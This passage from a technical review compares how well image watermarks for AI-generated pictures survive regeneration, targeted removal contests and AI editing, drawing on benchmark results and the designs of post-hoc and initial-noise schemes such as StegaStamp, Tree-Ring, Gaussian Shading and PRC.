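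Jeon and colleagues study how much payload can survive regeneration when the watermark can change the pixels by any amount. Their watermark can choose the generator's latent freely, provided that the resulting images follow exactly the same statistics as the generator's ordinary output. Some payload can then survive, and they calculate how many rounds of regeneration a payload of a given size can withstand. This does not conflict with the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, because such a watermark can change the image a lot.

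*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) also gives a proof in the watermark's favour. It shows that, for the paper's own initial-noise watermark, no efficient attacker who perturbs the latent can do noticeably better than one who adds plain random noise √2 times as large.

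## Tests on watermarks added to finished images

The theorem guarantees little at noise levels that leave a picture intact, so only experiments can show how well real detectors find watermarks in regenerated images. The first broad tests, in 2023 and 2024, covered a handful of watermarks with public code. Researchers have since tested dozens more.

### Faint marks and a strong one

Zhao and colleagues marked 500 photographs and 500 Stable Diffusion images with each of four watermarks: DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN, StegaStamp and SSL, which hides its bits in the features that an existing neural network extracts from an image. Before regeneration, the detectors found every marked image at a false positive rate of about 1%.

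The researchers then rebuilt the images with Stable Diffusion and two learned compressors, each at six strengths, and compared the results with five ordinary edits, including JPEG compression and blur. Regeneration removed more than 99% of the DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL marks, and it damaged the pictures less than ordinary edits that removed as many marks. For RivaGAN, it removed 98% of the marks while keeping the PSNR against the unmarked originals above 30 dB, which means a typical pixel error of no more than about 3%.

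StegaStamp was much harder to remove. The compressors did not remove it, and diffusion did so only with heavy noise, which also lowered the quality of the pictures. But StegaStamp's mark is also more visible. Its marked photographs looked slightly blurred and had a PSNR of 28.5 dB, against 39 to 42 dB for the other three, which makes its mark about four times as large as theirs in pixel distance. By PSNR, a StegaStamp photograph before regeneration is further from its original than a RivaGAN photograph is after regeneration.

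### Detection against damage

A removal rate means little unless the damage to the image is also measured. *WAVES*, presented at ICML in 2024, scores the two together. It compares StegaStamp with two in-generation watermarks, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring, under 26 treatments, including distortions such as rotation and blur, several kinds of regeneration, and adversarial attacks, which make tiny, calculated pixel changes to mislead a neural network. The test images came from three collections of 5,000 each, and the detectors ran at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

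The damage score combines eight quality measures, including PSNR and estimates of how similar two pictures look to a person or how attractive a picture is. Since the measures have different units, An and colleagues put each on a common scale based on all the altered images in the study. The least damaged tenth of these images score roughly 0.1 or less.

An and colleagues run each treatment at several strengths and rank treatments first by how much they have damaged the image when detection falls to 95%, then by the damage at 70%. For StegaStamp, regeneration with a single diffusion pass ranks first because it reaches the 95% point at a damage score of 0.33, compared with 0.42 for rotation and 0.85 for blur. But regeneration did not bring StegaStamp's detection down to 70% at any strength tested, whereas rotation did so at a damage score of 0.50 and left an average of 36% of the marks detectable.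 The top-ranked treatment may therefore not be the one that removes the most marks, because the ranking favours treatments that cause little damage by the time detection first drops.

The table gives the average detection rate over all the strengths tested. The last column gives the average damage to StegaStamp images, and the damage to the other images was similar.

| Regeneration | StegaStamp | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | Damage |
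|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned compressor | 100% | 83% | 52% | 0.34 |
| Autoencoder of a diffusion model | 100% | 99% | 22% | 0.24 |
| One diffusion pass | 94% | 61% | 0.1% | 0.33 |
| Two passes | 94% | 51% | 0.1% | 0.37 |
| Four passes | 91% | 44% | 0% | 0.48 |

Regenerating images four times removed only a few more StegaStamp watermarks than regenerating them once, but damaged the images nearly one and a half times as much. Giving the diffusion model a text prompt for the picture made almost no difference.

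The watermarks ranked differently under the adversarial attacks. All eight attacks left StegaStamp and Stable Signature almost fully detectable, but three cut Tree-Ring's average detection rate to between 45% and 50%. No single treatment was the most effective against all three watermarks. An and colleagues also tested whether a detector could still identify the user who made an image, which became harder as the number of possible users rose, up to a million.

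### Removal by people who want to succeed

In these comparisons, researchers applied fixed treatments and counted the watermarks that survived. Someone determined to remove a watermark can instead study the images and adapt the method. The 2024 contest Erasing the Invisible, held in connection with the NeurIPS conference, tested this kind of attack. It drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, according to *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* by Ding, An and colleagues.

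The Erasing the Invisible contest had two tracks of 300 images each. In the black-box track, entrants received watermarked images but were not told the watermarking methods, which is the usual situation when a company keeps its method secret. In the beige-box track, a label on each image named the method. Entrants there still did not know the watermark's settings or the generator behind the images (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025, *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*).

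The organisers scored each entry on the share of watermarks still detectable at a false positive rate of 0.1% and on a quality score based on eight measures. Lower is better on both, and the total score is the square root of the sum of their squares. The leading entries finished as follows.

| Place | Black-box: still detected | Black-box: quality score | Beige-box: still detected | Beige-box: quality score |
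|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 0.136 | 3.7% | 0.153 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.158 | 5.0% | 0.176 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.177 | 12.7% | 0.222 |

A team from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence led both tracks, leaving 13 of the 300 marks detectable in one and 11 in the other. On average, the top five teams removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images, and Ding and colleagues judged the visual quality of the results to be high. Human judges checked the leading entries because a team could have tuned its images to score well on the quality formula without making them look good. The winning team reported a PSNR of 28.1 dB for its StegaStamp images, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 4%.

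StegaStamp did far worse here than in *WAVES*. Half of the beige-box images carried a modified version of it, and the other half carried a variant of Tree-Ring. Even if all 11 surviving watermarks were StegaStamp's, the detector found it in only about 7% of its 150 images, compared with 94% after ordinary regeneration in *WAVES*. The two versions of StegaStamp differ somewhat, but that probably does not explain such a large gap. StegaStamp's resistance to a general-purpose diffusion model evidently does not extend to a method designed to remove StegaStamp.

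The contest provides less evidence about how much it helps to know the watermarking method. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) cites it as evidence that removal works better when the attacker knows the method, but the winning team's results in the two tracks differ by only two images out of 300, and the tracks used different images and watermarks. The black-box teams also worked out a good deal about the methods by sorting images by the traces that different watermarks leave.

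The contest used eight watermarking pipelines, from old and basic ones to the most advanced. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks* reports the organisers' conclusion that most were not robust enough against the leading teams. The winners all tailored their approach to the watermark. Teams could also submit up to five times a day and see their scores, whereas an outsider usually cannot query a company's private detector. The removal rates therefore show what skilled people can achieve with feedback, and ordinary regeneration will often remove fewer marks.

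### Newer watermarks

Since 2024, developers have made post-hoc marks fainter and given them larger payloads. Meta's Watermark Anything can recover separate 32-bit messages from small areas of a picture. Meta's Video Seal and Pixel Seal mark both images and video. Pixel Seal drops the usual pixel-by-pixel penalty for visible changes and relies on adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. *Pixel Seal* (2025) reports clear improvements over earlier watermarks in faintness and in robustness to a wide range of transformations.

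An independent comparison supports this for routine changes such as compression, resizing and cropping. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested 25 configurations of image watermarks under such changes and found that Pixel Seal offered the best balance of quality and robustness. The changes did not include regeneration.

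In a paper mainly about removing a watermark by writing a second one over it, Bulychev and colleagues also tested ordinary regeneration for comparison, on photographs and at a false positive rate of 1%. Two passes often removed fewer watermarks than one because each of the repeated passes used less noise than the single pass.

| Watermark | Bits correct after one pass | Detected after one pass | After two lighter passes | After four lighter passes | After a learned compressor |
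|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 52% | 8% | 20% | 3% | 31% |
| Video Seal | 55% | 26% | 48% | 11% | 93% |
| Watermark Anything | 58% | 35% | 48% | 27% | 1% |
| StegaStamp | 78% | 98% | 99.6% | 90% | 100% |
| RoSteALS | 83% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

All five detectors read at least 99% of the bits correctly before regeneration. Pixel Seal did best under routine handling, but its watermarks survived a diffusion pass least often. Good results under compression and cropping therefore give little reason to expect a watermark to survive regeneration.

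How watermarks rank also depends on which generative model regenerates the image. The learned compressor erased almost every Watermark Anything mark but left 93% of the Video Seal marks detectable, while a diffusion pass removed somewhat more of Video Seal's marks than of Watermark Anything's. RoSteALS, an older scheme from 2023, did best of the five. It places its mark in the latent of an existing autoencoder, so the mark probably takes a form that generative models tend to preserve.

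A watermark may be detectable but too damaged to trace an image. StegaStamp and RoSteALS protect their messages with error-correcting codes, which stop working when bit accuracy falls below roughly 90% to 92%. After one diffusion pass, the StegaStamp detector still found the watermark in 98% of the images, but only 78% of the bits were correct, which is normally too few to recover the message. A company could then tell that its generator had made an image, but not which customer had requested it. The compressor left 99% of StegaStamp's bits correct, so the message survived.

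W-Bench, a benchmark of AI editing, includes TrustMark, a watermark that carries 100 bits and works on images of any resolution. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to establish where images come from, reports that TrustMark's detector found 22% of marks after regeneration in this benchmark, compared with 92% for StegaStamp and 11% for RivaGAN, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. TrustMark's marked images had a PSNR of 41 dB, close to RivaGAN's 40 dB and far above StegaStamp's 30 dB.

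Faintness alone does not explain these results. CIN, a 30-bit watermark from 2022, was fainter than TrustMark, at 43 dB, yet its detector found 48% of the marks. CIN's payload is less than a third as long, which may have helped, and the two systems were trained differently. Some newer watermarks, trained to withstand regeneration, survive it while being about as faint as TrustMark.

InvisMark is fainter still, hiding 256 bits at about 51 dB, a typical pixel error of 0.3%. Its developers report a bit accuracy above 97% on their own set of image manipulations. For images with the same number of pixels, its mark is about a thirteenth the size, by pixel distance, of StegaStamp's mark in the photographs of Zhao and colleagues. If the program adds noise directly to the pixels, the theorem's guarantee would therefore need only about a thirteenth as much noise against InvisMark. InvisMark is thus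 an easier target in theory, but this calculation cannot give its detection rate.

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tests 32 watermarks, 26 of them added to finished images, against 34 treatments, including regeneration with autoencoders, Stable Diffusion and the newer generator FLUX. The main tests used 1,000 images from each of two collections and produced more than 2.8 million processed images. Which treatments worked best depended consistently on the type of watermark. Some watermarks that withstood ordinary distortions were highly vulnerable to a second watermark embedded over the first.

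### Why the numbers do not line up

StegaStamp has been through more of these tests than any other watermark, and its results range from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

| Test | Treatment | False positive rate | StegaStamp marks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulychev and colleagues | One diffusion pass at one strength | 1% | 98% |
| *WAVES* | One diffusion pass, average over several strengths | 0.1% | 94% |
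| W-Bench, in Jia and colleagues | Regeneration | 0.1% | 92% |
| Contest winners, in Shamshad and colleagues | Removal designed for the watermark | 0.1% | at most 7% |

The ranking of the watermarks varies less between tests than the percentages do. StegaStamp outlasted RivaGAN in the test by Zhao and colleagues and in W-Bench, and outlasted Meta's models in the test by Bulychev and colleagues. Comparisons within one test are fair because every watermark faces the same treatment. Jia and colleagues separate results from shared tests from figures that developers obtained under their own conditions, and do not average the two.

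Some of the variation comes from the false positive rate each test allows. To detect a 100-bit payload, a detector needs 63 matching bits at a rate of 1%, 66 at 0.1% and 74 at one in a million. A regenerated image with 70 matching bits therefore counts as detected in the tests above but not on a platform that requires the one-in-a-million rate. Many older studies gave no detection rate. Of six that An and colleagues list, three reported only bit accuracy, two reported detection at a 1% false positive rate, and one used a measure that covers all possible thresholds.

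The stated false positive rate may also differ from the real one. Zhao and colleagues required 59 of StegaStamp's 96 bits to match and treated this as a 1% threshold, but random bits would reach it about 1.6% of the time. The contest organisers set their thresholds using 10,000 unmarked images, so the threshold for a 0.1% rate depended on about ten of them. Abud and colleagues instead calculated theirs by assuming that each bit read from an unmarked image has a 50% chance of matching.

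TrustMark's detector has a built-in check that accepts any string of bits close enough to a valid error-correcting code. Bits from an unmarked image sometimes pass by chance. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the check reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version. They recommend comparing the bits with the payload the user expects. Detection rates from the built-in check can't be compared with those measured at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

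Regeneration strength varies even more. *TraceMark-LDM* (2025), which proposes an in-generation watermark, reports that the accuracy of the post-hoc marks it tested fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. But its weakest diffusion treatment used one and a half times as many noising steps as the strongest one used by Zhao and colleagues. Treatment that strong alters the image considerably, so the result does not contradict the high survival rates in *WAVES*. Averages over several strengths are also hard to compare, because adding a few gentle settings makes every watermark look more robust.

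Resolution matters because PSNR averages the error over pixels, while the theorem uses the total distance between two pictures. At the same PSNR, quadrupling the number of pixels doubles that distance. The images in WARP's additional tests range from 299 by 299 to 2040 by 1300 pixels, so at the same PSNR the distance is more than five times as great for the largest images as for the smallest. Developers also design watermarks for different image sizes. InvisMark is meant for high-resolution pictures, whereas the StegaStamp model used by Shamshad and colleagues works at 400 by 400 pixels.

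The type of processor used can also affect the result. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that two common types converted colours slightly differently, which changed some of the bits that detectors read from the same image.

Quality figures are just as hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues measured the regenerated image against the unmarked original, while Saberi and colleagues measured it against the marked input. This choice hardly matters for a faint watermark, but a StegaStamp image already scores only 28.5 dB against its original before regeneration. The damage score in *WAVES* depends on the other images in that study, so adding harsher treatments would lower every image's score without changing the images. A *WAVES* score of 0.3 therefore has no fixed equivalent in decibels, and neither does a quality score of 0.15 in the contest.

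## Watermarks placed in the noise from which an image is generated

A post-hoc watermark is a small change to a finished picture, so a generative model easily leaves it out when it redraws the picture. An initial-noise watermark is placed in the random numbers from which the picture is generated. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion start from a latent of 16,384 random numbers, arranged in four 64-by-64 grids. With the same prompt and a sampling method that adds no randomness, the same numbers always produce the same picture. Different numbers change the composition, such as the position of a lighthouse or the shape of the clouds. A company that picks the numbers by a secret rule therefore marks the picture's composition as well as its pixels.

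### Rings in the starting noise

Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the frequencies of the noise and looks for it again after inversion:

1. A program draws ordinary random noise and computes its Fourier transform, which describes each grid as a sum of waves. Entries near the centre of the transform stand for broad waves, and outer entries stand for fine ones.
2. The program overwrites a disc of entries around the centre with the key, a set of concentric rings with one constant value along each ring.
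3. It reverses the transform, and the diffusion model turns the resulting noise into a picture in the usual way.
4. To check a picture, the detector encodes it into a latent and runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise.
5. The detector computes the Fourier transform of this estimate and measures how far the entries in the disc are from the key.

Inversion is approximate. Each generation step uses the model's noise estimate to move from a noisier latent to a cleaner one, and inversion applies the same formula in the other direction. Exact inversion would need the model's estimate for the noisier latent, which is not yet known, so the detector uses the estimate for the cleaner latent, assuming the two estimates are nearly the same. The detector also doesn't know the prompt, so it uses an empty one. Wen and colleagues still detected nearly every watermark in unaltered images at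 a false positive rate of 1%.

The detector's decision rests on a statistical test. Inverting an unmarked picture gives numbers that behave much like ordinary noise, so the distance from the key follows a known distribution:

η = (1/σ²) × the sum over the disc of |key entry − recovered entry|²

Here σ² is the average squared size of the recovered entries in the disc. The detector uses η (eta) to compute the probability that an unmarked picture would be this close to the key by chance, and it reports a watermark when that probability is low enough.

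The rings help the watermark survive rotation, because turning a picture turns its Fourier transform by the same angle, which leaves a ring unchanged. Wen and colleagues compared the rings with a key of unstructured random values. After a 75-degree rotation, the detector scored a marked image above an unmarked one 94% of the time with the rings and 49% of the time with the unstructured key, which is no better than chance. Averaged over several ordinary manipulations, none of which was regeneration, the ring version had a detection rate of 69% at a false positive rate of 1%, against 45% for the post-hoc watermark RivaGAN.

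A Tree-Ring watermark carries no payload. A company could give each user a different key, but Wen and colleagues did not know how many keys a detector could tell apart.

### Bits in the signs of the noise

*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) stores 256 bits in the starting noise. The method makes 64 copies of these bits, enough to give one bit to each of the 16,384 numbers in the noise, and encrypts the result with a secret key so that it looks random. Each encrypted bit then sets the sign of one number, positive for a 1 and negative for a 0, while the number's size is random.

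The general rule also allows several bits per position. It divides the bell curve into slices of equal probability and uses the bits to choose a slice:

number = Φ⁻¹((i + u)/2ˡ)

- l is the number of bits stored at each position.
- i is the whole number that those bits spell out.
- u is a random number between 0 and 1, which places the result somewhere within the slice.
- Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the bell curve into a point on it, as in the removal theorem.

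Yang and colleagues chose to store one bit per position, so there are two slices, the negative half and the positive half. To read the payload, the detector inverts the image to estimate its starting noise, takes the sign at each position, decrypts the resulting string and takes the majority value among the 64 copies of each bit. In their tests, the detector read more than 99.9% of the bits correctly from untouched images and about 97% on average after nine kinds of ordinary damage.

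*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) also puts the watermark in the signs of the noise values, but chooses them with a pseudorandom code (PRC). The key is a set of secret rules, each covering a few positions and requiring, for example, that an even number of the values there be negative. For every image, the encoder draws a new pattern of signs that obeys most of the rules but looks random without the key. In ordinary noise about half the rules would hold, so a detector with the key checks whether unusually many do.

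The PRC watermark can carry a long message. Gunn and colleagues recovered 512 bits fairly reliably from damaged images, and up to about 2,500 from undamaged ones. Their detector checks whether a watermark is present, and a separate decoder, which is slower and less robust, reads the message.

### What each scheme guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can tell a marked image from an unmarked one in a reasonable computing time. If the cipher is secure, the signs of the numbers look random. Their sizes are random too, so the numbers look like those an ordinary generator starts from.

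This proof covers a single image. If the company reuses the same key and payload, every image starts from the same pattern of signs, so the images look more alike. Gunn and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten prompts and scored how different they looked. Unmarked images scored 0.757 and Gaussian Shading images 0.650, a difference that people can easily see. The published quality scores for Gaussian Shading did not show this loss, apparently because Yang and colleagues' code drew a new key for every image. A company could do the same, but its detector would then have to find the right key for each image.

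The PRC watermark has a stronger guarantee because each image gets its own pattern. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), which introduced these codes, defines an undetectable watermark as one that stays hidden even from someone who sees many outputs. No efficiently computable measure of quality or variety should therefore show a difference between marked and unmarked images. PRC images scored 0.759 for variety, practically the same as unmarked ones. Gunn and colleagues also trained a neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. It learned to recognise every other watermark they tested with perfect accuracy, but on new PRC images it was right half the time. This blocks the attack that Saberi and colleagues used against Tree-Ring, because that attack depends on training a substitute detector.

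The promise depends on the unproven but widely used assumption that it is hard to work out hidden rules of this kind from examples that sometimes break them. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) identifies this problem as learning parity with noise. The proof also doesn't cover the parameters that Gunn and colleagues chose in practice, and they advise against using their scheme where undetectability is critical. They mostly used rules that cover three signs each. Rules that cover two would make the watermark more robust, but fast methods exist for spotting them.

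Neither guarantee concerns removal. Someone who cannot tell whether a picture has a watermark can regenerate it anyway.

### A mark in the decoder

Stable Signature also adds its watermark during generation, but through the decoder rather than the starting noise. Fernandez and colleagues train an embedder and a detector together, discard the embedder, and then retrain the generator's decoder. For each training image, the decoder rebuilds the image from its latent and the detector reads 48 bits from the result. Training penalises wrong bits and visible differences from the original decoder's output. This retraining takes about a minute on one graphics processor and uses fewer than 500 images.

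A watermark placed in the decoder leaves the diffusion steps unchanged, so a marked generator composes the same scene as an unmarked one and differs only in how the decoder renders texture. A small network can read the watermark in a single run. Under regeneration, though, it behaves like a faint watermark added after generation. Yang and colleagues ran both this watermark and Gaussian Shading through several autoencoders and found that Gaussian Shading survived much better. They attribute this to Gaussian Shading marking a picture's content rather than its texture.

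### Why a faithful copy keeps the mark

Partial regeneration replaces an image's fine detail but keeps its composition. The composition comes from the starting noise, so inverting the regenerated image gives noise that still resembles the original noise.

Even a slight resemblance is enough to detect the watermark. In an unmarked picture, about half of the 16,384 signs agree with a given pattern by chance, and if the signs are independent, the share differs from 50% by more than one percentage point only about 1% of the time. A picture in which 55% of the signs agree is therefore almost certainly marked, although nearly half of its signs are wrong. *Hidden in the Noise* similarly explains that its watermark survives 50 regenerations because unrelated noises resemble each other so little that even a small remaining resemblance is detectable.

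Yang and colleagues directly tested the link between watermark and content. They inverted watermarked images to estimate the starting noise, flipped the signs of a random share of the noise values, and generated the images again. The payload stayed readable until about 40% of the signs had been flipped, which altered the images considerably. They regard the result as a different image, which the watermark was not meant to protect.

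Tree-Ring's watermark is less closely tied to what the image shows. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) found that its rings appear in finished images as a faint ripple unrelated to the images' content. The researchers could use this ripple to remove or forge the mark with minimal changes. Part of Tree-Ring's signal is therefore a pixel pattern with the same weaknesses as a watermark added after generation.

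### Uneven survival

The comparison in *Gaussian Shannon* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026), which also proposes a watermark, shows the largest differences. Each experiment used 1,000 generated images, which were then regenerated with a diffusion model. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with detection at a false positive rate of one in a million. Results for two later versions of Stable Diffusion were within five percentage points of these.

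| Watermark | Detected | Bits correct | Payload read without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Shading | 98% | 92% | 8% |
| Gaussian Shannon | 96% | 92% | 67% |
| Stable Signature | 26% | 58% | 0% |
| PRC | 16% | 62% | 15% |

Gaussian Shading and PRC both store their bits in the signs of the starting noise, so placement alone cannot explain why one did so well and the other so badly. The difference lies largely in how they cope with errors. Gaussian Shading needs a small majority among 64 copies. A PRC rule depends on several signs at once, and a single wrong sign reverses it. If a share p of the signs is wrong and the errors are independent, a rule that held in the original noise and covers t signs still holds with this probability:

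(1 + (1 − 2p)ᵗ)/2

For rules of three signs, the two schemes compare as follows.

| Signs read wrongly | Gaussian Shading bits correct after the vote | PRC rules that still hold (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 76% |
| 20% | 100% | 61% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 40% | 95% | 50.4% |

Zhang and colleagues measured 92% bit accuracy for Gaussian Shading, which by the same calculation means that about 41% of the signs were wrong. At that error rate, a PRC rule holds barely more often than by chance. The damage must have varied between pictures, since the PRC decoder still recovered the full message from 15% of them.

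The method of counting detections probably widened the gap. *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (2025) explains that a PRC decoder returns the message when the errors stay below a limit and otherwise can report failure. The share of PRC images detected, 16%, is almost the same as the share read without error, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues relied on the decoder's output to count detections and did not run the more robust detector. Gunn and colleagues did run it, at a false positive rate of 1% and with a more exact form of inversion. None of their ten types of attack pushed detection below 99% without making the images noticeably worse. Weaker regeneration in their tests may also explain some of the contrast.

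The figure for Stable Signature looks high. A 48-bit payload needs 85% of its bits recovered correctly to meet a false positive rate of one in a million, but the average after regeneration was 58%. Perhaps a quarter of the images kept their watermarks almost intact. Or Zhang and colleagues may have used the threshold for 256 bits, about 65%, for all the watermarks, in which case the false positive rate for Stable Signature would have been above 1%. In *WAVES*, a single diffusion pass left almost none of Stable Signature's watermarks detectable.

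Gaussian Shading was good at detecting a mark but poor at recovering its exact message. At an 8% bit error rate, about 20 of its 256 bits are wrong in a typical image. The message can still be matched to a user in a database, but a licence or digital signature with that many errors is useless. To reduce the errors, Gaussian Shannon first encodes the payload with an error-correcting code, then stores 16 copies of the resulting longer string. Voting across the copies removes most of the errors, and the code corrects many of the rest.

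### Starting again from fresh noise

These watermarks survive ordinary regeneration because it starts from a noisy version of the marked image. Liu and colleagues instead start from fresh noise, which contains no trace of the watermark, and guide the model to keep the subject and main outlines of the marked image. They compared the two methods on 1,000 images per watermark. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%, with the PSNR against the marked image in brackets.

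| Watermark | Before | One ordinary pass | Two ordinary passes | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 99% | 87% (25.6 dB) | 61% (23.3 dB) | 12% (19.3 dB) |
| StegaStamp | 100% | 99% (22.3 dB) | 94% (21.3 dB) | 1% (19.1 dB) |

The method left little or nothing of two of the most durable watermarks. Tree-Ring's 12% detection rate is still well above the false positive rate, so some of the original composition evidently survived along with the outlines.

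The new pictures reproduced the originals less accurately. Their PSNR of 19.3 dB means a typical pixel error of about 11%, twice that of one ordinary regeneration pass. However, they scored higher than ordinary regeneration on two automatic measures of image quality that use no original for comparison, and as a group they were statistically closer to the marked images. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that a low PSNR doesn't mean a picture is bad. That is reasonable if someone wants a convincing picture of the same scene, but less so for a portrait or a document, where a plausible replacement for a detail may be wrong.

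Their test included no other initial-noise watermark, so it doesn't show how Gaussian Shading or PRC would fare. Both spread their signal over the whole latent, but fresh noise breaks the connection they rely on, and the guidance preserves only part of the composition.

Later work has tried to remove marks with less damage to the picture. *TokenPure* (2025) aims to keep the regenerated image closer to the original. Aistov, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking*, removed or substantially weakened several of six diffusion watermarks while preserving perceptual quality. Gaussian Shading withstood the attack, which they attribute to the way it distributes its mark. This is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues. Tree-Ring, by contrast, confines its key to a disc of frequencies that covers roughly 310 of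 the 4,096 entries in a grid in the main experiments.

### Newer designs

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 try to fix specific weaknesses. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) uses a pseudorandom code to carry a 32-bit seed alongside the main payload. This probably lets the random pattern vary between images without the detector having to guess it, which would address the loss of variety.

Jia and colleagues list other methods in their review. MaxMark stores a larger payload in the diffusion latent, with reported gains in bit accuracy of up to 46%. ISTS changes both how the watermark is embedded and how it is checked, to resist both removal and forgery. GROW places 16 bits in the sampling process, with a reported message accuracy of 97.8%. NoisePrints leaves the generator's output unchanged and treats knowledge of the seed used to produce the noise as proof of origin.

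GenPTW embeds a 64-bit watermark while the image is being generated. After regeneration, its bit accuracy was 97.4%, compared with 60% to 63% for Stable Signature and two similar schemes. GenPTW also altered the images less than the other three did, with a similarity of 39.6 dB between its marked and unmarked versions.

Most of these results come from the designers' own tests, which used different images and treatments, and Jia and colleagues caution against ranking the methods by them. GenPTW's high scores, for example, apply to its own 64-bit set-up. The reported figures also do not show how well the newer watermarks survive regeneration from fresh noise, the treatment that damaged Tree-Ring most.

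### Costs

Some schemes give up variety or image quality for robustness. Wen and colleagues tried a version of Tree-Ring that fills the disc with zeros. It withstood most manipulations well, but its noise differed so much from ordinary noise that image quality fell, and it allowed only one key. The version with rings is a compromise between robustness, image quality and the number of keys. Even so, Gunn and colleagues found that Tree-Ring images differed from unmarked ones on a standard statistical comparison, as did those of Gaussian Shading and Stable Signature.

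Detection is slower than with a post-hoc detector, which runs a network once. Wen, Yang and Zhang and their colleagues all used 50 inversion steps, each of which runs the full diffusion model. Fewer steps can be enough for clean pictures. When Yang and colleagues generated images in 100 steps and inverted them in ten, the detector still read 99.9% of the bits. Fewer steps can be cut for damaged pictures, because inversion errors add to the errors from regeneration. Gunn and colleagues use a more exact inversion that also searches for the latent that best reproduces the picture.

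Detection also requires the generator's weights, so a newsroom can check a picture only by asking the company that holds them. Wen and colleagues consider this an advantage, because attackers without the weights cannot test whether they have removed a mark. However, a company with many generators may have to run a separate inversion with each model to check a single picture of unknown origin, which is part of Gowal and colleagues' case for post-hoc marks.

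Some sampling methods don't suit inversion. Tree-Ring was designed for one method, DDIM, and Gaussian Shading requires a sampler from the same broad family. Zhang and colleagues tried six samplers from that family and recovered the exact payload from 89% to 99% of images after ordinary damage, depending on the sampler. Gunn and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other kinds of generator if someone finds a good way to recover the starting noise.

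Open models create two further problems. A user who runs the generator can skip the watermark by drawing ordinary noise, which Stable Signature was designed to prevent. Anyone with the weights can also recover the starting noise of another user's harmless picture and use it to generate a harmful one. Yang and colleagues found that their detector would then trace the harmful picture to that user. They conclude that a company using Gaussian Shading has to keep its model private.

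## When AI editing erases a watermark by accident

Most people who run a generated picture through an AI tool want a better picture and don't care whether it carries a watermark. They remove a stranger from the background, ask for evening light or turn the picture into a short clip. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, call this benign editing, as opposed to choosing an edit in the hope of weakening a watermark. However, their paper doesn't show how often benign edits erase watermarks, because it describes its tables as "hypothetical but realistic".

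Everyday operations differ in how much of the image they redraw. Inpainting fills a region the user selects and should leave the rest unchanged. Learned compression rebuilds the whole image but is designed to reproduce the same pixels. An AI upscaler keeps the composition and generates new fine detail across the frame. An editor that follows written instructions may redraw everything, even if the instruction concerns a single object. An image-to-video model generates a series of new frames in which the objects or the camera move.

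### W-Bench

The broadest test of such edits is W-Bench, in which Lu and colleagues compared eleven post-hoc watermarks with VINE, a watermark they designed to survive AI editing. They used 10,000 photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, each with an editing instruction and a mask outlining a region. Three AI models edited 1,000 of the photographs by instruction alone. Two edited another 5,000 within masks covering 10% to 60% of the picture, and Stable Video Diffusion turned another 1,000 into video clips. They used the rest to test regeneration and ordinary distortions.

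The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the editors and difficulty levels in each category. VINE has two versions, and the table shows the more robust one.

| Watermark | PSNR of marked image | Regeneration | Whole-image edit | Region edit | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 37.3 dB | 100% | 93% | 97% | 36% |
| StegaStamp | 29.7 dB | 92% | 79% | 99% | 31% |
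| SepMark | 35.5 dB | 68% | 74% | 95% | 9% |
| TrustMark | 41.3 dB | 22% | 69% | 68% | 40% |
| PIMoG | 37.7 dB | 77% | 65% | 69% | 14% |
| MBRS | 27.4 dB | 99% | 60% | 94% | 14% |
| CIN | 43.2 dB | 48% | 46% | 59% | 3% |
| SSL | 41.8 dB | 6% | 29% | 28% | 4% |
| RivaGAN | 40.4 dB | 11% | 15% | 46% | 3% |
| DwtDctSvd | 40.4 dB | 2% | 13% | 37% | 1% |
| EditGuard | 37.6 dB | 3% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.2% |
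| DwtDct | 40.5 dB | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

How well a watermark survives regeneration is a poor guide to how well it survives editing. TrustMark survived whole-image edits three times as often as regeneration, while MBRS survived regeneration almost every time but whole-image edits only 60% of the time. Survival also varied widely between editors. MBRS marks remained detectable in 84% of images after InstructPix2Pix and 89% after MagicBrush, but in only 7.5% after UltraEdit. UltraEdit erased the most marks for nearly every watermark, and it also followed the instructions most closely of the three, as measured by an automatic comparison of the images with the text. Editors that follow instructions better may well erase more watermarks, but three editors are too few to establish this.

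Lu and colleagues found that the more durable older watermarks (StegaStamp, MBRS, SepMark and PIMoG) all put strong patterns into the low frequencies, which generative editing tends to preserve. CIN and TrustMark also concentrate on low frequencies, but more weakly, which may explain why they survived less often.

### Editing one region

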